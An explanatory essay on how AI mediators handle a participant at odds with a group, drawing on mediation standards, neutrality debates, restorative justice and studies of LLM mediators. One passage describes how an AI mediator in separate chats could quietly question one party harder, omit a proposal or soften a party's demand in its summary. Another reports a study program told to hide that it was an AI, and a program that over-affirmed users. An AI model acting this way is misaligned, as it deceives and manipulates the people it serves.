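# How an AI mediator should treat a participant whose interests conflict with the group

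## What an AI mediator does and how a participant can be at odds with a group

An AI mediator is a computer program that helps people reach an agreement but cannot impose one. Most current ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Some write a statement that a whole group might sign. Others run a discussion, carry offers between people who would rather not talk to each other, or do the reading and drafting for a human mediator. AI-driven mediation is not yet the norm but is gaining momentum, according to *AI Mediation*, an article from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. New products keep arriving, including a platform that Resolution.inc (2026) launched in December for disputes involving businesses, customers and AI agents.

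An AI mediator's job gets harder when one participant wants something the others do not. Here, "dissenter" means such a participant, whether or not they are right.

### Who decides, and who has to agree

Human practitioners deal with dissenters in mediation, restorative justice and ordinary group facilitation. These practices differ in who decides, whose consent the decision needs and what happens if there is no agreement.

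The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, 2005) define a mediator as an impartial third party who helps the parties communicate and negotiate, and who promotes voluntary decisions. Impartiality means freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice. Mediation is based on self-determination, which means that each party makes free and informed choices about both the process and the outcome, and may leave at any stage. A settlement therefore needs every party's consent. Without a settlement, each party falls back on its alternative, which may be a lawsuit or simply carrying on as before. Many countries require people to try mediation before they sue (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, *MedAIting with the Mediators*, 2026), but this requirement doesn't oblige anyone to settle.

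Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, and found that leading without authority was one of their central difficulties. "The mediator's job is not to decide," one told them. Another described people who air their grievances, agree to disagree and go back to work with nothing in writing. Mediators can still have influence without authority, and some of the business and small-claims mediators steered parties towards solutions more than the divorce and workplace mediators did.

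In restorative justice, the person who suffered a harm, the person responsible and often their families or neighbours meet with a facilitator to discuss what happened and decide together how to repair it. Both the person harmed and the person responsible must consent to take part, and the latter usually has to accept responsibility before anyone meets. If they cannot agree on a plan, the case normally goes back to the court, police force or school that referred it. The parties are not on an equal footing, because everyone knows from the start who wronged whom. That makes restorative justice an awkward model for treating a dissenter who has only disagreed, but its practitioners have long experience of helping one person speak in front of a group that disapproves of them.

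Group facilitation is the broadest of the three. A facilitator runs a group's discussion, whether or not there is a dispute, and the group's own rule determines how it makes decisions. A committee may decide by majority vote, a cooperative may let any member block a decision, and a manager may hear everyone out and then decide alone. Whether a decision requires a dissenter's consent therefore depends on the group's rule.

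Some facilitated events end without a collective decision. In a Deliberative Poll, a representative sample of the public discusses an issue with the help of briefing papers and experts, and then each person answers a confidential questionnaire. Citizens' juries and assemblies instead work towards consensus. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* (Mendelson, Siu and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a disadvantage because it may pressure people to agree.

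### Five households and a heat pump

One small case will serve throughout. Five households share a building and need a heat pump, an electric machine that draws warmth from the outside air and makes some noise doing it. Four of them want it under the fifth household's bedroom window, where it is cheapest. The fifth objects. There are three proposals:

- **A:** the cheap site, under the window.
- **B:** the cheap site, with sound insulation.
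- **C:** a dearer site, on the roof.

This looks like a conflict of interests, because all five households would share the saving from the cheap site but only one would sleep above the machine. But a participant can be at odds with a group in other ways, and an outsider would see the same refusal in each case. The fifth household may believe the machine is louder than it is. It may think that nobody should put machinery under a bedroom window at any price, or resent that the other four settled the matter among themselves first. It may also be a holdout, a participant who withholds needed consent to get better terms.

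The dissenter may also expect to win in court, possibly after consulting another chatbot. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys complained that clients' own use of AI gives them unrealistic expectations about their claims and gets in the way of settlement.

If the households can't agree, the outcome depends on the building's rule on consent. If a majority can decide, the four can install the heat pump under proposal A despite the fifth household's objection, and the fifth must live with the noise or sue. If all five must agree, the fifth household can stop the project, and nobody gets a heat pump.

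### What AI mediators do now

Programs that draft common statements collect people's written opinions and compose a text the group might endorse. The Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind, is one example. In the building, such a program would ask each household for a paragraph, then draft a statement for all five to consider.

Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform does a different job, moderating live video discussions among about ten people. The software keeps a queue of speakers and gives each of them 45 seconds at a time. It prompts people who have not spoken, intervenes when someone is uncivil, and takes the group through an agenda of proposals with arguments for and against each. The *Online Deliberation Platform* page of Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy lists projects in Japan, Hong Kong, Chile, Canada and the United States.

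*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* calls its platform "AI-assisted" rather than "AI-facilitated" because the platform leaves the decision to the group at crucial points. For example, it polls members on whether they have discussed a proposal enough before they move on. How this affects a lone member who wants to keep talking depends on how many votes it takes to close the discussion.

In 2021 a sample of 962 Americans used the platform to discuss climate and energy in 104 small groups, while 661 others only answered the questionnaires. The participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. Participants have rated the platform at least as highly as projects with human moderators. In 2024 Mendelson and colleagues used it in a randomised study of 2,419 people in Brazil, Colombia, Nigeria, Tanzania, Indonesia and India, who discussed antibiotic resistance. Support rose significantly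 for three-quarters of the 45 proposals. Both studies are good evidence that software can run such an event, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the moderator itself. The comparison groups had no discussion, so the shifts in opinion reflect the combined effect of the briefing papers, experts and talk.

The platform steps in on fairly simple cues, such as silence or an insult, but in a real quarrel a mediator has to judge when to intervene. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), an experiment that compared language models with novice human mediators, the mediator had both sides' stated preferences and decided after every message whether to intervene. Language models can be poor at that decision. In *CC-Mediation* (2026), a test on cross-cultural conflicts, current models scored below 33% on picking the right turn to intervene. This was partly because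 they tended to step in at fixed points in a conversation, and further training on examples corrected the timing.

Dyspute.ai's AI mediator, Adri, relays messages between two parties who need never meet. The company's founder, Renee Jackson, described the process in Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*. Each party first chats privately with the program about what happened, which dates and documents matter, and what a resolution would look like. This is a software version of a caucus, a confidential session between a mediator and one side, which 13 of the 21 mediators in Garcia Ayala and colleagues' interviews used. Adri then immediately sends both parties a non-binding settlement proposal, whereas a human mediator might first go through hours of bargaining. Each party votes on the proposal, and the other side can see the vote but not the private comments. The parties then vote on revised proposals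 or make counteroffers.

The trial version did not involve a human. Testers said they would feel more comfortable with one, so in the version the company released in January 2026, a human mediator can read everything, including private comments, and can step in. All of this comes from a founder's account of her own product. Her pilot programmes had only begun to produce data when she gave it, so it was too early to tell how well Adri's proposals serve either side.

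AI can also assist a human mediator from the background. The American Arbitration Association's *AI in the Mediation Room* describes a construction dispute with a 60,000-page record. The mediator used AI to find where the two sides' factual claims overlapped, which disputed items were worth most, and where the parties were closer than their rhetoric suggested. The mediator then used these findings to write up to ten questions for each side, and let each side amend the questions before the other saw them. Letting them do so was a sensible precaution, because a short list of questions is far easier to check than an AI's digest of 60,000 pages.

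Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 mediators, and 16 were interested in an AI co-mediator that would support a session without taking it over. The researchers see a difficulty, because the assistant has to put someone's values first, whether those of the lead mediator, a co-mediator, the parties, the host institution or the client who pays, and any choice will go against at least one of them.

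Very little of this fits the heat pump dispute exactly. Jackson designed Adri for two-party disputes and would leave complex disputes with many parties to humans. The construction case also had two sides. The systems made for groups produce non-binding statements or survey answers. The heat pump dispute falls somewhere between these two kinds of cases, since five households need one decision they can all accept.

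### The difference between a mediator and an arbitrator

An arbitrator decides the dispute. The two sides agree at the start to accept the arbitrator's ruling, called an award, so the award doesn't need their consent later.

The American Arbitration Association now offers an AI Arbitrator, which the law firm Dechert describes in *Arbitration* (2026). The software analyses the parties' position statements, exhibits and legal authorities, and writes a case summary that both parties check. A human arbitrator reviews the summary and the parties' comments, then has the software produce a legal analysis and a draft award. The human revises the draft, issues the award and takes responsibility for it. The association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the software as a tool for two-party commercial and construction cases that rest on documents alone. As of March 2026, it had not yet been used to issue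 an award, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

Adri's settlement proposal and the AI Arbitrator's draft award are both model-written texts on how a dispute should end, but a party can stop Adri's proposal by voting against it. A party to an arbitration can correct the case summary, but the award will bind them whether they like it or not. It is unclear how much of the decision a human arbitrator may leave to software. Law360, in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, reported on an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance on AI.

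### Challenge, accommodate or sideline

Unlike an arbitrator, a mediator cannot order the heat pump to be installed on the roof, but it still has to respond to the fifth household's objection.

One response is to challenge a participant, which means questioning, informing or trying to persuade them about their claims or choices. Mediators often do this in private. One of Garcia Ayala and colleagues' interviewees would ask a party, "Could you actually pay this?" Software can do it too. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) describes DELiberationIO, which leads each user through a Socratic dialogue that tests a view by asking questions about it. Washington, D.C. used it in city proceedings in July 2025. In the building, a mediator might ask the fifth household whether it has ever heard such a machine running. It might also ask the other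 four whether they would take the machine under their own windows, since the majority can be wrong too.

Accommodating a participant means changing the discussion or the agreement to meet more of their interests. Proposals B and C both do this, but they have drawbacks. Changing the discussion can have smaller ones. Under the *Model Standards*, a mediator who sees a party struggling to follow or take part should look for adjustments that would enable them to do so.

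Sidelining a participant means reducing their influence or proceeding without their consent, openly or not. The four households would sideline the fifth openly if they voted proposal A through. Online moderators routinely sideline people. In *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model*, Heitmayer (2026) analysed interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who together moderated 123 forums. Like theorists of deliberation, they valued civility and rational argument, but they put excluding "bad faith" participants ahead of equality. They used "bad faith" in a fairly narrow sense, to mean repeatedly refusing to make good a breach of the rules, the kind of breach that moderators meet with warnings and temporary bans. A household that keeps rejecting proposal A is not acting in bad faith in this sense, because it has not broken a rule.

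An AI mediator can challenge, accommodate or sideline a participant without anyone noticing or intending it. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers on language models in human decision-making and identifies 17 roles that designers give the models. In tests of the roles on real medical diagnostic cases, the choice of role could change both the model's output and the decision. Medical diagnosis is very different from a dispute over a heat pump, but whoever sets up a mediator also has to choose its role, perhaps between "take notes" and "build consensus", and the households involved may never see the instruction.

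If the program talks to each household separately, each sees only its own chat. The program could ask the fifth household five sceptical questions and the others none, and nobody would know. It could leave proposal A out of its first draft to spare the fifth household's feelings, and the other four might assume that the site had turned out to be impractical. Or it could report "we will not accept a machine under our bedroom window" to the group as one household's concerns about noise. The fifth household might notice the change if it read the summary closely, but the other four would have no reason to check and would go on to discuss how much insulation to buy.

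## What neutrality requires when one party is weaker or outnumbered

People mean at least three different things by "neutral," and a mediator often can't deliver all of them at once. This complicates requiring neutrality, the obvious safeguard against a program that quietly softens one household's demand or questions one household harder than the rest.

### Three meanings of neutrality

A mediator can be neutral by having no stake in the result. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Neutrality* (Mayer, 2012) gives the example of a mediator in a dismissal dispute who lacks this neutrality because they might get the job if the employee goes. A less obvious case is a mediator who gets regular work from the large law firm on one side and will probably never meet the opposing small firm again.

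A mediator can also be neutral during the discussion by giving the parties the same time, the same kind of questions and the same patience. Lastly, a mediator can be neutral about the outcome, which means neither preferring a decision nor influencing what the parties decide.

In the heat pump dispute, the mediator can't give equal time both to each household and to each side. Suppose it has 15 minutes and gives each of the five households three. Everyone then hears 12 minutes in favour of the cheap site and three against it. If the mediator instead divides the time equally between the two sides, the fifth household gets seven and a half minutes and each of its neighbours gets less than two. Either division could affect what the group decides, and even a mediator with no stake in heat pumps has to choose one.

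A party can also be outnumbered without being weak. The fifth household is weak if the building decides by majority, but if all five must agree, it can veto the project and the other four have to bargain for its consent. *The 'Neutral' Mediator's Perennial Dilemma* (Bogdanoski, 2009) points out that power also varies with the subject and the relationship, so a wealthy executive may dominate a commercial negotiation but have little influence over a spouse or a child. A mediator who decides in advance that the lone objector needs protecting may be helping the party with the most leverage.

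The *Model Standards* of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution require impartiality and never use the word "neutrality". A mediator who can't be impartial must withdraw. A mediator must also avoid conduct that looks partial, and should not be prejudiced by a party's background, beliefs or performance at the mediation. The mention of performance matters for a dissenter, who may argue badly or lose their temper when four people disagree with them at once. A mediator's fee should not depend on the result, and the parties may pay unequal shares only if this doesn't make the mediator less impartial.

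The *Model Standards* require a mediator to be impartial, but not to give each party equal time or to have no effect on the outcome. They use "shall" for compulsory duties, such as impartial conduct, and "should" for duties that allow exceptions when there are very strong reasons. Helping a party who struggles to take part is a "should".

### Is a mediator responsible for a fair agreement?

In 1981, Lawrence Susskind and Joseph Stulberg argued in the *Vermont Law Review* over what neutrality requires of a mediator, and mediators still cite the exchange. Susskind, a planning scholar at MIT, thought that mediators in environmental disputes should be accountable for the agreements they helped produce. Stulberg, then at Baruch College, replied that anyone who accepted that duty would no longer be a mediator.

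Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, began by contrasting environmental disputes with those between unions and employers. In a labor dispute, the law identifies the two sides, neither really wants a strike, and they will meet again in a few years. If both are happy with the deal and it holds, people assume the mediator did a good job. An environmental dispute usually has many parties, and it may be unclear who they are. Those who want to stop a project may have no reason to bargain. The damage can be permanent and may fall on people who took no part in the negotiations.

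Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, rejected the idea that environmental disputes were special. A wage settlement could also hold back public transport, put more cars on the road and permanently worsen air pollution, yet nobody concludes from this that a labour mediator may insist on the best possible wage settlement.

Susskind then argued that satisfying the parties isn't enough, because they may be satisfied at someone else's expense. He examined three mediated settlements and found that none of the mediators had worried much about outsiders. At Brayton Point, a Massachusetts power station that switched from oil to coal, the public had no direct part in the talks, and the agreement risked worsening acid rain across the Northeast. In the dispute over the Foothills water project near Denver, local environmental groups joined only after the main parties had settled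 the basic points. The mediators also influenced the substance of the agreements by looking for trades, packaging issues together and using the momentum of the talks to pressure holdouts. Susskind reasoned that if mediators already influence the result, they should be accountable for it.

From this he derived three duties: to see that someone represents and protects the interests of absent people, to make agreements as fair and stable as possible, and to make sure that the agreements set good precedents. A mediator might have to strengthen a weaker party's ability to negotiate. If power was so unequal that a mutually acceptable agreement was unlikely, the mediator should probably refuse the case.

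Stulberg agreed that mediators are active but thought the duties Susskind proposed were unworkable. He argued that a mediator cannot deal with absent people without knowing who they are, what they want most or what they would have said. If mediation protects the public badly, he thought, the community should use a different procedure. He was equally sceptical that a mediator should check whether the parties had found all the available joint gains, meaning improvements that would help someone without hurting anyone. The mediator would have to work out every technical option and how everyone affected would value it. Even if a mediator could identify the right answer, Stulberg questioned who had authorised the mediator to hold out for it, and he called the idea an invitation to philosopher-kings.

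His other objection was practical. The Foothills mediator was a congressman who had publicly backed one party's position beforehand. Stulberg doubted that the other parties would tell such a mediator which compromises they could live with. He also asked whether a mediator with a preferred outcome might schedule meetings at times when "obstreperous" parties would find it hard to attend. A dissenter should care most about this objection, because a mediator who feels responsible for a good result has a motive to get round whoever is blocking it. Susskind conceded that the forceful intervention he wanted could make a mediator lose the appearance of neutrality and the parties' trust.

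Stulberg did not think mediators had to help with whatever the parties wanted. If an employer and a union agreed on a racially discriminatory hiring policy, the mediator should press them on whether it was legal, whether they would accept it as a general principle, whether their own members would tolerate it and whether it served their interests. If they persisted, the mediator could withdraw as a matter of personal conscience, not as part of the job.

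The two men met again on a 2011 panel, recorded in *Core Values of Dispute Resolution* (Mayer, Stulberg and colleagues, 2012). By then they were closer in practice than in theory. Susskind said he had never meant that a mediator should speak for an absent group. He would ask whether that group ought to see a draft, and warn that the group might block the agreement later. Stulberg tested him with a divorce that would affect a 14-year-old whose parents both refused to let anyone represent her. Susskind said he would try to change their minds, and that if he failed, he could insist only by leaving. They still disagreed over whether a mediator should promote a "wise" agreement, one that makes good use of the available information. Stulberg objected that this would require the mediator to judge the substance of the agreement. According to Stulberg (2012), Susskind calls the mediator "n+1", where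 n is the number of stakeholders, rather than a neutral.

Much of Susskind's argument doesn't apply to the fifth household, because it is present, but it does apply to the people next door. Proposal C, which would spare the fifth household by putting the machine on the roof, might send the noise through a neighbour's skylight, and all five households could still happily sign it. A mediator who asked whether anyone had spoken to the neighbours would satisfy Susskind and give Stulberg little to object to. Stulberg would have a strong objection if the mediator refused to help until the neighbours had consented, because that would give a veto to people whom the building's rules don't mention.

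Stulberg seems right about the mandate. Susskind is right that a mediator influences the result anyway, and Stulberg deals with this better in his practical advice than in his theory. A question such as "Have you asked next door?" can change the agreement as much as an argument for a particular site. The question is easier to defend because the households can answer it however they like.

### Does neutrality help the stronger side?

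Critics have argued that equal treatment isn't neutral when the parties start out unequal. In *Practice and Paradox*, Cobb and Rifkin (1991) compared mediators' accounts of neutrality with what happened in their sessions. They found that the person who speaks first tends to set the terms, while the second speaker has to answer that story and never quite gets to tell a different one. If four households open by explaining how much the cheap site would save, the fifth may spend its three minutes on whether a quiet bedroom is worth the money and never raise its real complaint, which might be that the others settled the matter before the meeting.

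Grillo (1991) argued in *The Mediation Alternative* that compulsory mediation between separating parents could harm many women and some men. Mediators discouraged anger and talk of past wrongs and wanted the parents to focus on the future. Such a rule applies equally to both parents, but it puts a much heavier burden on the one with something to be angry about. An AI moderator that intervenes when someone is uncivil could have the same effect on a dissenter, because participants who are content rarely need to raise their voices.

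Mayer agrees that trying to be neutral can advance the stronger party's cause. He also describes the opposite mistake, which many mediators have told him about. They notice that they like one party better, overcompensate, and do that party a disservice.

Correcting an imbalance is risky because the mediator has to judge who is weaker, how much help would even things up and when to stop, without having been given authority to settle these questions. The other side may also see the help as bias. *Disputing neutrality when mediation empowerment is perceived as bias* analyses a session in which a party accused an experienced mediator of not being neutral, for the first time in her career. One possible trigger was her effort to empower a participant. The session was one of 30 that the researchers had on video, so it shows how such a complaint can arise, but not how often. Mediators sometimes describe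 a double bind, in which intervening looks partial and holding back may leave one side unprotected. Bogdanoski thinks the bind is less severe than it appears, because what counts as neutral depends on the parties and the circumstances, and a mediator can legitimately step in to stop one party from exploiting another. That may be true, but the mediator still has to decide what counts as exploitation.

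The objection about authority is strongest when a mediator tries to correct the outcome, for example by refusing to write up proposal A because it seems unfair, and weaker when the mediator helps someone take part. On the 2011 panel, Mayer described an Alaskan study of child protection cases, in which parents face lawyers and social workers who deal with each other all the time. The researchers randomly assigned some families to spend three hours with the mediator beforehand to learn what to expect. This preparation left the decision to the participants. In Mayer's account, those families had better discussions, reached richer and more durable agreements, and were happier with the result. He gave no figures, but random assignment makes this better evidence than mediators' impressions.

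Such help will still affect the outcome, and the stronger party might have done better without it. The mediator can reduce the problem of authority by asking for permission. Before anyone argues about the window, the mediator could ask the households to choose between equal time for each household and equal time for each side. Stulberg accepted that parties may knowingly engage someone who will intervene more, though he would not have called that mediation.

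### What mediators say they do

Douglas (2008), in *Neutrality in Mediation*, asked Australian mediators how they understood neutrality in practice. She wrote to a panel of more than 100 mediators at a government-run community mediation service in Brisbane, and ten volunteered. They had two to 12 years' experience and dealt mostly with neighbours and families. Douglas held unstructured interviews of about 50 minutes with each of them in 2002, then sorted the transcripts by theme.

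The mediators still valued neutrality, but they explained it through self-determination. Being neutral meant keeping their own agendas out of a dispute that belonged to the parties. When a mediator felt the urge to intervene, the test was whose needs intervening would serve. This understanding of neutrality allowed them to treat people unequally during the discussion. One would paraphrase more for a less articulate party. Another, if one person had 80% of the airtime, would try to give the other an equal opportunity to speak within a couple of hours, and considered that sufficient even if the person didn't take it.

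Self-determination helped the mediators less when the imbalance lay in the substance of the dispute. One mediator described a woman who was settling a parenting dispute without legal advice and to her own disadvantage. The mediator asked whether advice might reveal better options, but the woman wanted the matter over with, and the mediators let the settlement go ahead. "I still struggle with it," the mediator told Douglas. In a contract dispute, a party said in a private session that the contract forbade getting legal advice. The mediator doubted that some of the contract's clauses were enforceable, but the service did not allow mediators to give opinions. The talks ended in some kind of agreement that the mediator thought was bad for that party.

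Interviews with ten volunteers from one service can't show how common these views are, and Douglas, who was trying to develop a theory, did not claim they could. The interviews also record what mediators said about their work, and the critics complain that mediators' accounts differ from what they do. Douglas conducted a second round of interviews elsewhere in Queensland in 2007, and it supported the main finding. *Neutrality in 2020*, a later reply to Stulberg, also questions whether practitioners still understand the commitment to neutrality as he intended it.

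Mediators who share a commitment to self-determination can still make different decisions. For *Ethical Challenges for Mediators around the Globe*, Noone and Akin Ojelabi (2014) gave 21 experienced Australian mediators hypothetical cases and asked what they would do. Their answers differed significantly on several points, which the researchers attributed to "individual moral compasses".

Neutrality is harder in groups. Douglas notes that even with two parties, only one could have complete self-determination, since each limits the other. A mediator who tells five households "it's your decision" has not specified which of them decides. If four can outvote the fifth, saying this may amount to siding with the four.

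### Restorative justice and non-domination

A restorative justice facilitator is supposed to look after both the person who caused the harm and the person who suffered it, and see that both can speak and leave with some dignity. But the facilitator isn't neutral about the harm itself, because the meeting starts from the premise that it was wrong. Howard Zehr, one of the founders of the field, has objected to calling such meetings mediation because the word suggests two disputants who share the blame, which a burglary victim, for example, doesn't want to hear.

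A program that also assumed wrongdoing in the heat pump dispute would probably treat the fifth household as the culprit, because that household is causing the delay.

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite's standard of non-domination carries over better. His *Setting Standards for Restorative Justice* (2002) requires restorative meetings to meet this standard whatever else they achieve. The idea comes from republican political philosophy, which Braithwaite developed with Philip Pettit. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices as they please, without having to answer for it. Even if they are kind and never use that power, the other person still has to keep on their good side. In a restorative meeting, someone must counter any attempt to silence or dominate a participant. Braithwaite would rather another participant did this than the facilitator, who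 should first give them the chance.

Under non-domination, the four households would have to let the fifth attend, help it have a say, give it reasons it could dispute and leave it some way to appeal. The fifth could bring a friend or someone who knows about acoustics, much as both sides bring supporters to a restorative meeting. This would make it feel less outnumbered than extra speaking time would. If one of the four said, "Let her finish," it would probably help more than the same words from a program. The four might still vote for proposal A, because non-domination limits how they may use their numbers but does not guarantee that the dissenter will win.

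The same standard applies to the fifth household if the building requires unanimity. A household that can veto a proposal without ever explaining why also has the power to interfere at will. The mediator could then reasonably ask the fifth household for its reasons and for an answer to the insulation proposal, just as it would ask the other four to justify themselves under majority rule. An advantage of this standard over backing the weaker party is that the mediator doesn't need to decide once and for all which party is weaker. Applying it still takes judgement, since people will disagree about when persistence becomes domination.

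### When the mediator is a model

Human mediators have leanings too, but these differ from one mediator to another, as they did among the 21 mediators Noone and Akin Ojelabi studied. A language model can bring the same leanings to every group it serves. Suppose a slight preference for whatever most people want changes the outcome of one dispute in 50. A human mediator with 50 cases a year would change about one outcome. A model with 100,000 cases would change about 2,000, all in favour of the majority. Each group would see only its own result, so no one involved could tell it from a fair one. Detecting the bias requires testing the model on many comparable disputes.

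Replacing the mediator may not help either. Susskind worried about people who mediated only once, because dismissing them had little effect on their careers. An AI mediator may instead be hard to replace, because a household that distrusts one product and switches to another may get the same model.

A model owns no flat in the building and doesn't have to live with a heat pump, so it may appear to have no stake, but the company that sells it may have one. If the company charges by the settlement or advertises its settlement rate, it profits when the fifth household gives in and loses when the talks fail. Under the *Model Standards*, a human mediator must not undermine a party's self-determination for the sake of a higher settlement rate. The households should ask how the company makes its money and who is paying for the model. If the other four have bought the subscription, the fifth has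 good reason to ask what instructions the model has received.

Precedent also matters more when one model mediates many disputes. Susskind thought that even an informal settlement could become binding in practice on others in a similar position. If the model suggests sound insulation in every dispute about a noisy machine, insulation could become the normal answer, and a household that held out for the roof would begin to look unreasonable. Stulberg's question about who authorised the mediator then applies to the model's preference for insulation, which thousands of groups would share without having voted for it.

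But a model's operator can write down some of what a human mediator leaves to instinct, such as how to divide the time, when to help a struggling participant and whether to mention the people next door. The households can then read and change these rules. They would do best to agree on the rules before anyone makes a proposal, while none of them knows who will be outnumbered.

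## Finding out why a participant objects

Once the households have agreed on the rules, the mediator has to find out why the fifth one objects, because a response that suits one reason can be useless or harmful for another. A noise measurement may satisfy a household that has overestimated how loud the machine is, but it wouldn't help one whose landlord has told it to say no.

### Six reasons for the same refusal

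The fifth household could refuse proposal A, the cheap site under its window, for at least six reasons:

| Cause | In the heat pump dispute | What might change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A real cost borne by one person | Someone there works nights and sleeps in the morning | A quieter machine or another site |
| A factual mistake | The household has read the noise figures for an older, louder model | Hearing the new one run |
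| A conflict of values | It believes that machinery has no place under a bedroom | Probably only another site |
| A principled objection on behalf of others | It would sleep soundly, but the frail man next door might not | Hearing from him |
| Bargaining for advantage | The noise doesn't bother it, but it hopes the others will pay its share | A better deal, or doubt that one is coming |
| Fear or pressure | Its landlord has threatened to end the lease unless it refuses | A safe way to answer freely |

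These causes can overlap, since a night worker may also exaggerate the problem to get better terms. A night worker and a holdout might ask for the same payment, one as compensation for lost sleep and the other because the neighbours can afford it.

Offering Proposal C, the roof, reveals more than offering money because the roof costs every household more, including the fifth. A household that only wanted money should dislike the roof, since it would be paying extra for quiet it doesn't value, while a light sleeper should welcome it. The test isn't conclusive, because a holdout could praise the roof expecting that the other four would never pay for it.

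The mediator also has to ask the people who agree what they think privately. Suppose the second household supports proposal A at the meeting, then tells the mediator in private that it hates the proposal. It may rely on one of the others for childcare, or it may have seen how the group treats the fifth household and given in to pressure to conform. A mediator that questioned only the open objector would report a split of four to one when it was really three to two.

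### How practitioners find out

A position is what someone demands, and an interest is the need or concern behind it. Roger Fisher and William Ury popularised this distinction in *Getting to Yes* (1981) with a story about two people quarrelling in a library over how far to open a window. The librarian asks each of them why. One wants fresh air and the other wants to avoid a draught, so she opens a window in the next room. Fisher and Ury advise negotiators to ask "why?" to understand the other person rather than to demand a justification. They also suggest asking "why not?" to learn what stops the other person from accepting a proposal.

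In the building, "not under our window" is a position. If the interest behind it is being able to sleep between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m., the households could run the machine mostly at other hours, which none of the three proposals includes.

Repeatedly asking why works better for objections based on real costs than for those based on values. A household that objects to machinery under bedrooms may have no further need behind its objection, and may find the fourth "why?" patronising. The method also depends on candour. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) explains that both sides share the gains from disclosure, but only the person who discloses risks exploitation. If the fifth household admits that it could accept insulation, the other four have little reason to keep discussing the roof.

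For this reason, practitioners often start with private conversations. Before a consensus process on a new road, for example, a facilitator may interview the people with a stake in it, ask each of them whom else to interview, and report the range of concerns without saying who raised which. If someone objects on behalf of others, the facilitator can ask those people directly. In restorative justice, the facilitator meets each side beforehand to explain what will happen, check that each person is coming freely, and ask what they want to say and whom they would like to bring. Someone who dreads the joint meeting can say so without the other party present.

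Family mediation has stricter rules, because a husband or wife may agree to something out of fear. Standard IV of the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) requires the mediator to meet each party separately and confidentially. The mediator must examine whether each party can make free and informed decisions and whether the process is likely to be safe. The mediator must also ask about barriers to taking part, such as language, literacy, cultural norms, financial pressure and difficulty with technology.

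Standard V requires the mediator to screen each party separately and confidentially for domestic abuse before asking for consent to mediate. Domestic abuse includes coercive control, which is conduct that subordinates another person's will through means such as intimidation or isolation. Screening first makes sense because a frightened person may agree to mediation out of the same fear that would later lead them to accept a bad settlement. If abuse may be an issue, the mediator asks each party in private whether they expect to be safe and able to decide for themselves. The mediator must also watch for signs of abuse throughout the mediation, even if the screening found none. The standards have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them.

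Five neighbours with a heat pump don't need the full procedure, but a household that rents from one of the others may need a chance to say so privately.

Many mediators hold no substantive talks before the first session. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped these talks in civil cases and 61% did in family cases. Time and cost are common reasons. Software has an advantage here because it can talk to all five households at once.

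### What an AI can learn by asking

Bergen and Kraus built a program for these private talks and compared it with professional mediators. Thirty-eight students each played a housemate in a dispute over chores, guests and quiet hours, and spent eight to ten minutes preparing with either the program or a human mediator. The program used GPT-4o for four tasks: predicting the student's priorities, asking questions, checking each message before it went out, and writing a report for a human mediator. It inferred preferences more accurately than the human mediators, with a typical error of 0.61 against 0.95.

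The program was worse than the humans at questioning what students said. About 37% of its messages affirmed the student, compared with 19% of the humans' messages. Students who had talked to the program rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important than before on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a human rated them 0.36 points less important. The program's affirmation may have hardened students' positions, although the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

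The researchers then told the program to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask what would happen if a housemate saw things differently. With 22 new students, affirming messages fell to 17%. Trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly, but the group was small. Neither experiment followed the students into an actual negotiation, so it's unclear whether the preparation helped them reach a better deal.

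The program was instructed not to mention in its introduction that it was an AI, and to acknowledge this only if asked. This would be a poor model for real disputes, because members of a household need to know that they are talking to an AI when they decide what to confide. AFCC says that mediators should explain the technology and get informed consent before using it.

People may also answer more openly after they have a deal. Yang and Nyarko asked pairs of Americans to negotiate the sale of a web domain. In one group, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and seller separately and proposed a revised agreement, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. Average satisfaction in this group was 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.9 in the group without interviews. The proposals almost never changed the price, but added terms such as payment dates and help with the transfer.

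The timing helps because a buyer with an urgent deadline has good reason to hide it while the price is still being negotiated, but much less reason once the price is fixed. But being candid was unusually easy in this experiment because participants were playing roles and could paste their instructions into the chat. The comparison group had no similar conversation, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention.

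The households could follow the same order by adopting a provisional plan, letting the mediator interview everyone, and then changing the plan only if all five agreed. The fifth household could then reveal its night shifts without making its position worse. But if the provisional plan is proposal A, the household has already lost most of what it cared about, so this protection helps it little.

It is unclear whether people confide more in machines than in humans. Yang and Nyarko cite one study in which people disclosed more when they believed their interviewer was a computer, and another that found no real difference.

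### What an AI can infer from text

A mediator can't ask about everything, so it also has to infer some interests from what people write. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, tested this on 150 recorded conversations between people dividing food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person had a private ranking of the three items. A general model with 70 billion parameters identified the full ranking 37% of the time and the top item 63% of the time, compared with 17% and 33% for random guessing. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on the task reached 54% and 76%.

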